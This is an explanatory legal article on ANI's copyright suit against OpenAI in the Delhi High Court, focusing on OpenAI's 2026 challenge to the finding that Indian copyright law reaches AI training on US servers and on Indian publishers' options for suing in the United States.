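# Indian copyright suits against foreign AI developers after OpenAI's 2026 challenge in the Delhi High Court

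## What is OpenAI asking the Delhi High Court to decide?

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, is asking the Delhi High Court to overturn a judge's provisional view that Indian copyright law can govern *overseas training*, meaning training in which the developer stores and processes the data on servers outside India. The judge took that view in July 2026 in *ANI v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit about the use of news reports to train and run ChatGPT, although he refused to restrain OpenAI while the case continues. Asian News International (ANI), a large Indian news agency that syndicates text, photographs and video to subscribers, including leading news publications, brought the suit in November 2024. It was the first Indian media organisation to sue OpenAI, which counts India among its biggest markets by number of users. OpenAI made its request on 21 November 2026, as Reuters reported in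 *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). If the company succeeds, Indian publishers may have no way to challenge overseas training in their own courts.

### The suit and the July ruling

To build a large language model, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from websites, and splits it into small units called tokens. The model repeatedly predicts missing words and adjusts itself after comparing each prediction with the original text. ANI's *training claim* is that OpenAI infringed its copyright by copying and storing its reports for this purpose. ANI's *output claim* is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those reports. The answers draw partly on what the model learned in training and partly on *retrieval*, in which the chatbot fetches outside text, such as a live web page, when it answers.

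OpenAI keeps and processes its training data in the United States, but ANI typed its test prompts and received the disputed answers in Delhi. Most of the argument about foreign servers therefore concerns only ANI's claim about training, not its claim about the answers.

At the first hearing, on 19 November 2024, the court framed four issues:

1. whether storing ANI's material to train ChatGPT infringes its copyright;
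2. whether using that material to generate answers does so;
3. whether section 52 of the Copyright Act, 1957 excuses the use;
4. whether Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

The court also appointed two *amici curiae*, or independent advisers. Trade bodies soon asked to join because the court's answers would affect many copyright owners besides ANI. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, which represents record labels, broadly supported ANI. A generative AI start-up, Flux Labs AI, and two think tanks, IGAP Project and Broadband India Forum, broadly supported OpenAI. The court let all six argue only the legal issues. It heard arguments on twenty-one days between February 2025 and March 2026.

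Justice Amit Bansal had to decide a much narrower question than the suit raised. ANI had applied for an *interim injunction*, an order restraining a party until the court decides the case, to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using ANI's copyrighted works. An applicant for such an order normally has to show a credible legal case, a balance of convenience in its favour (refusal would hurt it more than the order would hurt the other side), and harm that money could not repair. Justice Bansal also weighed the public interest, as Indian courts do in intellectual property cases.

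In his ruling of 24 July 2026, he refused the injunction. He took the provisional view that OpenAI's storage of ANI's reports for training was *fair dealing*, one of the listed uses that section 52 permits without the owner's consent. He also provisionally found that the Indian Act can apply to that training even though it happened on American servers.

ANI's claim over ChatGPT's outputs and its request for an injunction both failed in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). Justice Bansal found that the answers ChatGPT produced by retrieval were not substantially similar to ANI's reports, and that ANI had not shown that the model memorised and repeated them. He noted that money could compensate ANI for any loss, since it had itself offered OpenAI a licence for a stated fee, and that ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers. In his view, an injunction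 would have hurt OpenAI in ways that money could not repair, along with the millions of people in India who use ChatGPT and the Indian companies developing their own models.

All of these are *prima facie* findings, meaning provisional views that a judge forms to decide on temporary relief, before a trial has tested the evidence. Justice Bansal closed by writing that his observations "would have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit". Headlines saying the court had cleared OpenAI of infringement left this out, but the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the ruling does not decide the whole case.

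ANI appealed within weeks to a *Division Bench*, two High Court judges who hear appeals from a single judge of that court. According to Jha's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*, ANI argues, among other grounds, that OpenAI has no right to make and store copies of a news report just because it is publicly available, and that Justice Bansal extended the exception for commercial purposes further than the Act allows. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that ANI also argues that section 52 is a list of specific exceptions, and that "private or personal use, including research" cannot cover commercial exploitation at scale. On 15 September Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice on the appeal, directing OpenAI to respond, and set the next hearing for 5 December.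 Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (2026) also reports this order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The court first takes up the suit and frames four issues |
| 27 March 2026 | Argument ends and the court reserves judgment |
| 24 July 2026 | Justice Bansal refuses the interim injunction |
| 15 September 2026 | The Division Bench issues notice on ANI's appeal |
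| 21 November 2026 | OpenAI files its challenge to the finding on overseas training |
| 5 December 2026 | Date the Division Bench set for the hearing |

### Two questions inside the word "jurisdiction"

The fourth issue was whether Indian courts have "jurisdiction", a word lawyers use for two different things. *Forum jurisdiction* is the court's power to hear a suit against this defendant. *Territorial reach* concerns whether an Indian statute governs what the defendant did, given where the act took place. A plaintiff can establish the first and still lose on the second. Suppose two neighbours from Delhi rent cars on holiday in France and collide, and one sues the other back home. A Delhi court can hear the case because both live in the city, but the judge could not sensibly blame the defendant for driving on the right, because the Indian rule of keeping left does not govern French roads.

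Justice Bansal treated the two questions separately, as did the law firm AZB & Partners (2026) in its note on the ruling. He had little difficulty with forum jurisdiction. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets an owner sue where it resides or carries on business, and nobody disputed that ANI has its registered office and principal place of business in Delhi. OpenAI also offers its service to users in Delhi, where the answers that ANI complains of appeared. OpenAI had argued that its terms of use send disputes to the courts of San Francisco, and that ANI could not use the output claim to bring the training claim into an Indian court as well. ANI replied that its rights come from a statute and do not depend on a contract between OpenAI and its users.

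The Act's territorial reach was the harder question. OpenAI argued that the Act does not apply outside India and that its training happens there. Justice Bansal accepted that the Act has no force outside India, but he treated storage on American servers as the last step in a chain of events that began with access to ANI's works from India. He held only that, on a *prima facie* view, "it cannot be said at this stage" that applying the Act to the alleged infringement would be extraterritorial. He did not declare that the Act governs overseas training.

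OpenAI disputes territorial reach in its November filing, according to Reuters. Reuters frames the dispute as one over where publishers can sue, which sounds like a question of forum, but it mentions no renewed objection to forum jurisdiction. The distinction matters for ANI because, if OpenAI wins on territorial reach, the Delhi court keeps its power over the company and can still try the output claim. The court would also remain competent to hear the training claim, but no Indian statute would support that claim.

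### What OpenAI argues, and why the winner is complaining

OpenAI's argument has two parts, and it needs both. First, OpenAI argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright. Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner, such as copying, and reading a web page is not one of them. Second, OpenAI argues that Indian law does not extend to training on servers abroad. If only access happened in India, and access does not infringe, then any infringement took place where the Act does not apply. In the words of the filing, "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India".

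The word "admittedly" overstates the agreement between the parties, who agree on where the servers are but not on where training begins. In its statement to Reuters, ANI argued that training begins when OpenAI takes material from the agency's Indian website, and that this brings the process under Indian law. On that account, the taking is part of the infringement, and the acts are not "entirely" outside India. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether fetching a page and storing it abroad are two acts, of which only the second matters to copyright, or one act that crosses a border.

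OpenAI is challenging a judgment it won because ANI's appeal puts that win at risk. OpenAI escaped the training claim in July because Justice Bansal thought its use was fair dealing, and ANI wants the Division Bench to reverse that conclusion. Without fair dealing, the finding on territorial reach would leave OpenAI exposed to Indian law. If OpenAI gets that finding overturned, the training claim fails at this stage even if the Division Bench rejects fair dealing, because the Indian statute would not apply. OpenAI also has a wider reason to challenge the finding, which could expose it and other foreign developers to suits by Indian publishers who are not part of this case. A provisional view from July is easier to overturn now than after other judges have begun to rely on it.

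OpenAI's filing is more likely a *cross-objection* than a separate appeal, though the public reporting does not make this clear. Indian courts ordinarily hear appeals against orders, so a party that got the order it wanted has nothing to appeal. But under Order XLI, rule 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs civil suits, a respondent to someone else's appeal may file a cross-objection to a finding that went against it, even if it won the case on another finding. That closely describes OpenAI's position. Reuters calls the document a "filing" and elsewhere mentions "the appeal", but the second phrase may mean ANI's appeal. ANI's comment on "the appeal" concerns fair dealing, the subject of ANI's own challenge, and the Division Bench had already set 5 December for ANI's case. The distinction probably matters less than it seems, because under the same rule a court may still decide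 a cross-objection after the other side withdraws its appeal.

In their challenges to the July ruling, ANI wants to keep the finding on territorial reach and overturn the one on fair dealing, while OpenAI wants the reverse. ANI devoted as much of its public reply to the November filing to fair dealing as to territorial reach. It said the appeal would test whether a corporation earning billions can rely on an exception for private use and research. That statement describes ANI's case fairly but does not answer the point about territory.

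Nearly everything public about the filing comes from Reuters, which owns 26% of ANI. Reuters discloses the stake and has said that it is not involved in ANI's business practices or operations. Its direct quotation from the filing is reasonably safe evidence of what OpenAI argued. But the short news report quotes only one sentence and summarizes two arguments, so OpenAI may well have made other points to the court. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the request for comment.

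### The hearing of 5 December

The outcome of the hearing set for 5 December 2026 is unknown. No report of it had appeared by that day, and the judges may not have sat. The date is a Saturday, and the Delhi High Court's *Calendar 2026* (2025) lists it only as a reserve sitting day, for use if an unforeseen holiday closed the court earlier in the year. The court had separately planned to make the first and third Saturdays of each month regular working days, which would have included 5 December, but it put that plan on hold in July, according to SCC Online's *Delhi High Court defers first third Saturday court sittings* (2026). The Division Bench nevertheless chose the date in September, and Reuters was still giving it on 30 November. Until a new order or report appears, Justice Bansal's provisional findings stand, including the one that OpenAI wants removed.

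## Does Indian copyright law reach AI training done on foreign servers?

The finding that OpenAI wants removed takes up less than three of the 135 pages of the July judgment, Bansal's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026). OpenAI has the stronger argument on the wording of the Copyright Act. The judge traced a chain of events from India to the United States but did not identify an act in India that the statute reserves to the copyright owner. ANI may still be able to identify one, since the finding is provisional and no trial has examined how its reports reached OpenAI.

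### The court's power to hear the suit

Section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure ordinarily requires a plaintiff to sue where the defendant resides or carries on business, or where the *cause of action* (the facts that entitle the plaintiff to sue) wholly or partly arose. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets copyright owners sue where they themselves reside or carry on business. It applies "notwithstanding anything contained in" the Code, so an owner who satisfies it need not also satisfy section 20.

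The Supreme Court limited this privilege in *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015). It explained that Parliament wanted to spare owners from having to sue in a distant court. An owner whose principal office is in the same place as the infringement must therefore sue there, and cannot choose a faraway city just because it has a branch there. ANI sued in its home city, so the limit does not affect it.

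Justice Bansal relied on both section 20 and section 62(2), and did not rule separately on OpenAI's argument about its terms of use. *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, argues that the section 20 reasoning is thin. It warns that if plaintiffs can give a court jurisdiction by typing prompts in its territory, those in later AI disputes may shop for a favourable court. The criticism is fair, but ANI's suit can rest on section 62(2) alone.

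Counsel also cited two older decisions on the choice of court. In one of them, *Exphar SA & Anr. v. Eupharma Laboratories Ltd. & Anr* (2004), the Supreme Court considered whether the Delhi High Court could hear a suit under section 62(2). A lower bench had stressed that the disputed goods were traded outside India. According to extracts published by Tax Management India, the Supreme Court held that the bench had misread section 62 and had wrongly looked beyond the plaint, the document that sets out the plaintiff's claim. The Federation of Indian Publishers cited *Exphar* to show that section 62 gives copyright owners an additional place to sue.

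In *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009), the Division Bench held that a Delhi court does not have jurisdiction over a defendant who runs a website from elsewhere merely because the site is accessible in Delhi, as PSA Legal's *Jurisdiction of world wide web* explains. The plaintiff must show *purposeful availment*, meaning that the defendant deliberately sought business there. Trade bodies supporting ANI pointed to OpenAI's paying subscribers in Delhi. OpenAI replied that the test cannot give a court jurisdiction over events outside India. Whether or not that reply succeeds on jurisdiction, the fact that OpenAI sought customers in India does not show that it copied anything there.

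### The chain from India to America

Justice Bansal's chain runs from access in India, through transmission abroad, to storage in America. He gave three reasons for keeping the training claim under Indian law:

1. The Act does not require a court to cut this chain and examine only the last step.
2. If it did, infringers could escape Indian law by moving the last step to servers abroad.
3. The training claim is tied to the output claim, because ChatGPT's answers depend on training and appear in Delhi.

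OpenAI and the judge agree that the Act applies only within India. Section 1(2) provides that the Act "extends to the whole of India", and section 13 provides that copyright subsists "throughout India". Most countries treat copyright the same way. Courts generally apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, a principle that Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* describes as widely accepted. The owner of an Indian news report therefore holds separate national rights in it, so Indian law governs copying in India and American law governs copying in the United States.

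As the judgment records the arguments, the idea of a chain came from Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the court's two independent advisers, rather than from ANI. He argued that the court should look at the training claim as a whole, including the access to data in India and its transmission abroad. ANI's counsel concentrated on where ANI could sue, and said that the location of OpenAI's servers was "of no consequence" to that. ANI has since taken up Ramanujan's point in its statement to Reuters.

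OpenAI argues that access alone does not infringe copyright, and it makes a similar argument about transmission. According to *OpenAI挑战印度版权管辖* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on Reuters, OpenAI argues that accessing public content from India and sending it elsewhere does not mean that the training took place in India. If both arguments are right, every step before storage is lawful, and the remaining question is whether a series of lawful acts in India can bring a later act in America under Indian law.

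### Which act in India needed ANI's permission?

Section 14 of the Act gives the owner the exclusive right to do or authorise certain acts. For written works, one of these acts is reproduction, which under section 14(a)(i) includes storing the work electronically. Parliament added the storage wording in 1994 to keep up with digital technology. Under section 51(a)(i), a person infringes copyright by doing, without a licence, anything that the Act gives the owner the exclusive right to do.

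Read with section 1(2), these provisions require ANI to identify a listed act that OpenAI did in India. For example, a *crawler* (a program that visits web pages and collects their contents) requests a news report from ANI's website, ANI's server sends the page, and OpenAI then saves it.

Requesting a web page is not one of the acts that require the copyright owner's permission. Sending the page may involve making copies, but ANI's own server makes them and sends the page to anyone who requests it. Saving the page is clearly reproduction, but OpenAI says it does this in the United States. The only act that clearly needed ANI's permission therefore seems to have happened abroad.

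Justice Bansal's later analysis of infringement supports the same conclusion. He held that storing a literary work electronically, even temporarily, violates the owner's right unless an exception applies. He did not treat access or transmission as infringing. Even Ramanujan told the court that "infringement occurs when Open AI stores the data of ANI". If storage is the infringement, access and transmission explain how the work got to America, but they do not move the infringement to India.

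The judge's refusal to divide the chain of acts has the same difficulty. Liability under section 51 depends on whether a person has done a reserved act, so a court has to look at individual acts. If a tourist photographs a page in a Delhi library and flies home to Boston, the copy was made in Delhi, and Indian law governs it wherever the phone goes next. If a librarian instead reads the page over the telephone to someone in Boston, who types it out, the chain still begins in Delhi, but the copy is made in Boston. An ordinary web request is closer to the telephone call.

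ANI's best reply is that OpenAI's crawler fetches pages in order to save them, and a page can't be copied without being fetched, so fetching and saving are one act of reproduction. But section 14 reserves reproduction, not preparation for it. Justice Bansal also held that the purpose of storing a work is irrelevant to whether the storage infringes under section 51. If purpose can't excuse storage, it would be odd for OpenAI's purpose to turn fetching, which is not a reserved act, into an infringement.

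His broad view of storage may also help ANI if OpenAI ran its crawler on a rented computer in Mumbai. That computer would hold each page, perhaps for a second, before sending it to America. On his reading, this would be reproduction in India, and ANI would not need the chain. OpenAI might invoke section 52(1)(b), which excuses some transient or incidental storage during electronic transmission. The judge mentions no such copy in India when discussing reach, but evidence of one could emerge at trial.

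The Act expressly covers some copies made abroad. Section 51(b)(iv) makes it an infringement to import infringing copies into India, except for one copy for the importer's private and domestic use. But ANI's reports went from India to foreign servers. The import rule might matter if a trained model were itself an infringing copy and someone brought it into India, but ChatGPT users receive answers, not a copy of the model.

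ANI may also have to prove which OpenAI company did the copying, since the defendant, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is one of several in the group. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI denied in its defence that it owned or leased the servers that hold the training data, and that it was responsible for operating ChatGPT. Justice Bansal did not address these denials in discussing jurisdiction.

### Would OpenAI's view invite evasion?

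The judge's worry about evasion is easiest to understand with an Indian developer. Suppose a company in Bengaluru collects Indian news reports, stores them on rented servers in Singapore, trains a model there and sells it in India. It would be strange if renting those servers let the company avoid Indian copyright law. OpenAI, by contrast, is an American company that says it trains in America, and the judgment does not suggest that it moved its training there to escape Indian law.

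The argument is also partly circular. A company evades Indian law by moving an act abroad only if Indian law would otherwise have governed that act, and whether it would have is the point in dispute in OpenAI's case.

Legislatures can address the problem by extending a statute to conduct abroad. India's Parliament did so in the Information Technology Act, 2000, which also applies to contraventions committed outside India. The European Union's AI Act requires providers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to comply with its copyright rules wherever they trained the models, as LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* points out. India's Copyright Act has no similar clause for training, so a court that adds one by interpretation is making a choice that Parliament did not make.

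The judge's approach could also subject a developer to dozens of copyright laws at once. Large training collections draw on websites from all over the world. If accessing a page from a country were enough to apply that country's copyright law to a later copy, those laws would apply even to a developer storing everything in one American data centre. Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Feba Sara Vinu of NALSAR University of Law, who wrote the LiveLaw article, observe that the ruling lets an Indian court reach conduct largely abroad as long as it has one connection to India. They attribute this partly to ANI's place of business in India. The office matters a great deal to where ANI can sue, but it does not show where OpenAI copied anything.

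### The link with ChatGPT's answers

The judge's other reason for keeping the training claim under Indian law was that training "cannot be entirely divorced from the output claim". This reason has the advantage of a clear link to India, since ANI received ChatGPT's answers in Delhi.

His own findings on those answers weaken the connection. ANI's complaint relied on fourteen works that it published in August and September 2024. OpenAI told the court that the training data for GPT-4 ended in April 2022 and for GPT-4o in April 2024, so neither model could have learned from those works. As SpicyIP explains, the judge accepted that ChatGPT had instead found them through web search, which means its answers did not come from training copies of them.

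Training has a looser connection to ChatGPT's answers in India, because the model can turn a web page into a fluent answer only after training on a great deal of text, probably including older ANI reports. This connects every work in the training data with every answer the model gives. If that were enough for Indian law to apply, it would govern the entire training of any chatbot that people use in India, including training on works that never passed through an Indian server. The connection also does not answer OpenAI's objection, because an answer in Delhi does not show that OpenAI made its training copies in India.

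### The precedents

Justice Bansal relied on two Delhi decisions for territorial reach. Both support a court's power to hear a case more strongly than they support applying the Copyright Act abroad.

In the suit behind Bhat's *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors* (2016), Blueberry, a Delhi publisher, alleged that an app called "Story Time for Kids" had copied four of its children's stories. It sued companies whose platforms offered the app, including Amazon. Amazon replied that its app store served only customers in the United States, and disclosed 33 sales there, worth about $25 in total. A single judge removed Amazon from the suit, but a Division Bench restored it as a defendant.

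The Division Bench held that Amazon had to answer the suit because it did business in Delhi, even if no infringement had taken place in India. That ruling concerned forum jurisdiction. The bench did not find that Indian law applied to the American downloads, and it wrote, "That the Copyright Act applies territorially is undeniable." It called Amazon's account of its download restrictions "contentious" and declined to accept it without a trial.

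OpenAI therefore had good reason to cite *Blueberry* as well. Justice Bansal read it as rejecting Amazon's territorial argument, but the bench had left that argument for trial. ANI's case also lacks the same factual dispute, since the parties agree that OpenAI's servers are in America, though it remains unclear how ANI's reports got there. *Blueberry* may justify waiting for evidence on that point, and so supports his finding that he could not rule out the Act's application "at this stage". It gives much less support to his earlier, stronger statement that OpenAI's argument is "untenable".

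The other decision, *Neetu Singh & Anr. v. Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022), concerned course materials that people were sharing through channels on Telegram, a messaging service. The copyright owners wanted to know who ran the channels. Telegram kept its data in Singapore, but Justice Prathiba Singh ordered it to disclose the details. Otherwise, she reasoned, the owners would be "completely remediless against the actual infringers". She added that, with cloud computing, "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied".

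That remark helps ANI more than any other in the precedents, but the facts of that case were different. AZB & Partners' *Foreign Intermediaries Having Servers Outside India Could Be Directed to Disclose Identities* (2022) explains that the court relied on Telegram's wide availability in India and on infringement that had occurred there. People in India were circulating the copies, even though the copies might have been stored on a server in Singapore. SpicyIP adds that the dispute was over an order to disclose information, so the court did not have to decide whether the Act covers infringement abroad.

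Justice Bansal noticed that the Telegram material had circulated in Delhi, but he still called the reasoning "fully applicable" to OpenAI. This fits poorly with his view of fair dealing. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains that he found OpenAI's use "private" because only its own models could access the training data. Copies that nobody outside the company can see do not circulate in India as the course materials did. The Division Bench can depart from *Neetu Singh*, a single judge's decision, but *Blueberry* will carry more weight because another Division Bench decided it.

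### The court's advisers disagreed

Professor Arul George Scaria, the other independent adviser, had cited *Blueberry*, *Neetu Singh* and *Exphar* to support the court's power to hear ANI's suit. But on territorial reach, he agreed with OpenAI that the whole training process took place abroad and that accessing data from India did not bring the alleged infringement under the Indian Act. He also mentioned *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which the claimant did not press its training claim in Britain because the training had taken place elsewhere.

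Ramanujan supported ANI on the law's reach, though he spoke of the court's "jurisdiction" and did not always separate the two questions. His argument about access and transmission became the core of Justice Bansal's reasoning. The judge recorded the contrary view of the other adviser, Scaria, but did not answer it in explaining his decision. On fair dealing, the judge accepted much of what Scaria had proposed and rejected Ramanujan's narrower reading of "private use".

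Neither adviser's opinion binds the judges in the appeal, but one court-appointed adviser, with no client to protect, has already made OpenAI's central argument about territory. The Division Bench will therefore have to address the statutory argument itself and cannot dismiss it as a foreign company's convenient excuse. ANI can point out that the other adviser found the chain persuasive.

### One article, three routes

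Even if the Division Bench accepts that a chain beginning in India is enough, someone will still have to decide where the chain begins. SpicyIP objects that OpenAI accessed the works online, not "from India" as such. Suppose, for example, that ANI publishes a report about a flood in Assam and OpenAI stores a copy on a server in the United States. The copy could have got there in three ways.

| Source of the copy | What happens in India | Where the chain begins |
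|---|---|---|
| ANI's web server in India | ANI's server answers OpenAI's request | India |
| A cache in Singapore | Nothing when OpenAI makes its request; the cache copied the page from India earlier | Singapore, unless the earlier copying counts |
| A web archive in the United States | Nothing when OpenAI downloads the page; the archive's crawler visited India earlier | The United States, unless the archive's visit counts |

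The first route fits the judge's description. OpenAI's crawler requests the report from an Indian server, which sends it abroad. OpenAI can still argue that its only act reserved to the copyright owner was storing the report in America, but the process at least begins with its own request to a computer in India.

In the second, ANI uses a *cache*, a store of copies kept closer to readers so pages load faster. A computer in Singapore already holds the flood report and sends it to OpenAI without contacting India. A court could treat the chain as starting in India only if it counted the earlier copying into the cache, which ANI itself arranged. The result could also depend on timing, because if the Singapore copy had expired, the cache might fetch a new one from India before answering. Two requests for the same report, an hour apart, could then have different legal consequences, although OpenAI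 would notice no difference.

The third route is likely to be common. The Bansal judgment notes that developers usually take web text from large collections of pages that someone else has already crawled, such as Common Crawl. In this example, the archive saves the flood report from ANI's website, and months later OpenAI downloads that copy in the United States. Only the archive obtained the report from India, so a court would have to explain why another organisation's visit forms part of OpenAI's infringement. It might do so if there were evidence that the archive had acted on OpenAI's behalf.

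A court could avoid these distinctions by reading "from India" to mean that the work is Indian. All three chains would then begin in India, because an Indian agency wrote and first published the report. But this reading would make the work's origin decisive, whereas the ordinary rule depends on the country for which the owner claims protection. It would also protect Indian works wherever they are used, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's starting point that the Act has no force outside India.

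OpenAI could also have copied ANI's reports from the websites of ANI's subscribers, who republish them. If a newspaper in Dubai published the flood report on a server in Germany, OpenAI could have copied ANI's words from that server without accessing ANI's website.

The judge's discussion of reach does not establish which route OpenAI used to obtain ANI's reports, or where the server that supplied them was. AZB & Partners consider it still open for trial whether the Act applies to all aspects of overseas training. ANI's server logs could show visits from OpenAI's crawler, but if a cache answered a request before it reached India, the company running the cache might hold the record. A download from an American archive would leave no trace on ANI's server, so ANI would probably need OpenAI's records of where its training data came from.

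## Could Indian publishers sue over training in other countries instead?

If the Division Bench decides that the Indian Act does not reach overseas training, an Indian publisher can still sue where the training took place, which for OpenAI is the United States. An American court would not need the Delhi judge's chain of events, because saving a report on an American server is copying in America. But a publisher without American copyright registrations would probably recover little, and part of its claim may already be too old to bring. American courts also have not settled whether training a chatbot is fair use.

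### Whose law an American court would apply

In *Itar-Tass Russian News Agency v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a Russian-language weekly in New York had copied about 500 articles from Russian newspapers and the news agency Itar-Tass. The federal appeals court in New York used Russian law to decide who owned the articles and American law to decide whether the weekly had infringed. An Indian publisher could expect the same treatment, since India and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. How OpenAI obtained a report would no longer matter, as long as it saved the report in the United States.

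Newspapers could still have trouble because they may not own the relevant copyright. Russian law left the copyright in individual newspaper articles largely with the journalists, so the newspapers in that case lost much of their claim, while Itar-Tass kept its own. Section 17(a) of India's Copyright Act similarly gives a newspaper's proprietor the copyright in employees' articles only for publication in newspapers, magazines and similar periodicals, unless their contracts say otherwise. The journalist owns the remaining rights, which seem to include copying for AI training. A newspaper would therefore need to check those contracts before suing anywhere, including in India. ANI is better placed because the general rule in section 17(c) gives an employer the whole copyright, although OpenAI might argue that a news wire is itself a "similar periodical" under section 17(a).

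### Registration decides how much the suit is worth

Section 411(a) of the American copyright statute requires owners to register a work with the US Copyright Office before they sue over it, but only if it is a "United States work". A report first published in India ordinarily is not one. OpenAI could reply that a web page appears everywhere at once, so the report was first published in the United States too. ANI could reasonably answer that India's copyright term is too short for the report to count as a United States work. Under the statute, a work published simultaneously in the United States and another treaty country counts as one only if the other country protects it for at least as long. India generally protects written works for 60 years after the author's death, and the United States for 70.

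Foreign owners get no such exemption for damages. Section 412 denies lawyers' fees and *statutory damages*, which a court can award without proof of loss, if the infringement began before the owner registered the work. The only grace period is for works registered within three months of publication. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

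Suppose OpenAI infringed copyright in 10,000 of an Indian publisher's news reports. The publisher could claim between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion if it had registered the reports in time and the court counted each one as a separate work. Without timely registration, it would have to prove its losses or the share of OpenAI's profits that came from its reports. The obvious measure of loss is the lost licence fee, which a court might set low because the publisher's site is one of millions in the training collection.

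Registering now would not fix this for past training. It could help with later copying, although courts often treat repeated infringement of the same work by the same defendant as having begun with the first copy. Registration is more useful for new reports. Since July 2024, the Copyright Office has let publishers register a month of updates to a news website in one application, for $95.

A publisher without registrations might also sue under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits bypassing technical locks such as paywalls and, in some circumstances, removing copyright notices and authors' names. The Act provides its own statutory damages, and courts have generally not required registration to claim them. Such claims against OpenAI have had mixed results in New York. One judge dismissed a claim by the news site Raw Story in 2024 because it had shown no concrete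 harm, while another let part of a similar claim by The Intercept proceed.

According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Canadian news publishers brought DMCA claims against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in October 2026 over the circumvention of technical protections. An Indian newspaper with a paywall could consider the same approach, but it would be less useful to a publisher whose reports are free to read.

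### Time, cost and evidence

A copyright owner has three years to sue in the United States after a claim accrues. OpenAI told the Delhi court that GPT-4's training data ended in April 2022, so the company probably copied much of that material more than three years ago. However, many American courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. ANI knew of its training claim by November 2024, when it sued in Delhi, so under this rule it would have until about November 2027 at the latest. The Indian suit might not pause the American time limit.

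The discovery rule is uncertain. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the US Supreme Court assumed the rule applied without deciding whether it is correct, and held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for older infringements. If the court rejects the rule, claims over the earliest models would be too late. New copying for a newer model would still start its own three-year period.

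The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on litigation over generative AI in 2024. Few Indian publishers could afford that. American lawyers do take copyright cases for a share of the winnings, but they have much less reason to when a client cannot claim statutory damages or recover its legal fees.

American procedure would help ANI find out how its reports reached OpenAI. Parties in American courts can demand extensive documents from each other before trial, and OpenAI has let The New York Times's lawyers search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. ANI might get some of this evidence without suing in America. A federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, lets an American court order someone in its district to produce evidence for use in a foreign case. The judge could refuse, since OpenAI is already a party in Delhi and the court there can order it to produce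 documents.

### Would OpenAI win on fair use?

OpenAI's main defence would be *fair use*. The Indian Act lists permitted purposes, whereas American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to AI training in the same week of June 2025. Both ruled for the developer on training, but their reasoning conflicted.

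In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use because it used the books for a very different purpose from reading. He did not extend that ruling to Anthropic's permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic settled the claims over that library for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic was paying for piracy after winning on training, although Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The case is therefore of limited use to a news agency whose reports OpenAI could have copied from open websites.

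Indian authors could share in the Anthropic settlement, which covered about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. The author's nationality did not matter, but the author or publisher had to have registered the book in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. An Indian novelist's book from a New York publisher would often qualify, but a Hindi novel published only in Delhi almost certainly would not, even if Anthropic had downloaded a pirated copy. The settlement did not cover news reports.

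In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had produced no meaningful evidence of market harm. He thought training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing text. Justice Bansal cited *Bartz* instead of *Kadrey* by mistake in one paragraph of his July ruling, and the Delhi High Court issued a correction three days later.

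The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using *headnotes*, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database attaches to court decisions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court saw the central issue as the use of headnotes to train a competing product.

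Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the Ross case as a warning for chatbot developers. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, and Ross's tool, unlike a chatbot, did not generate text. Before the ruling, Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* noted that the judges were sceptical of a system that served the same end function as the original. ChatGPT does far more than deliver news. It is most like Ross's tool when someone asks it for the day's headlines instead of visiting a news site, but a publisher objecting to that would be complaining more about ChatGPT's answers than about its training.

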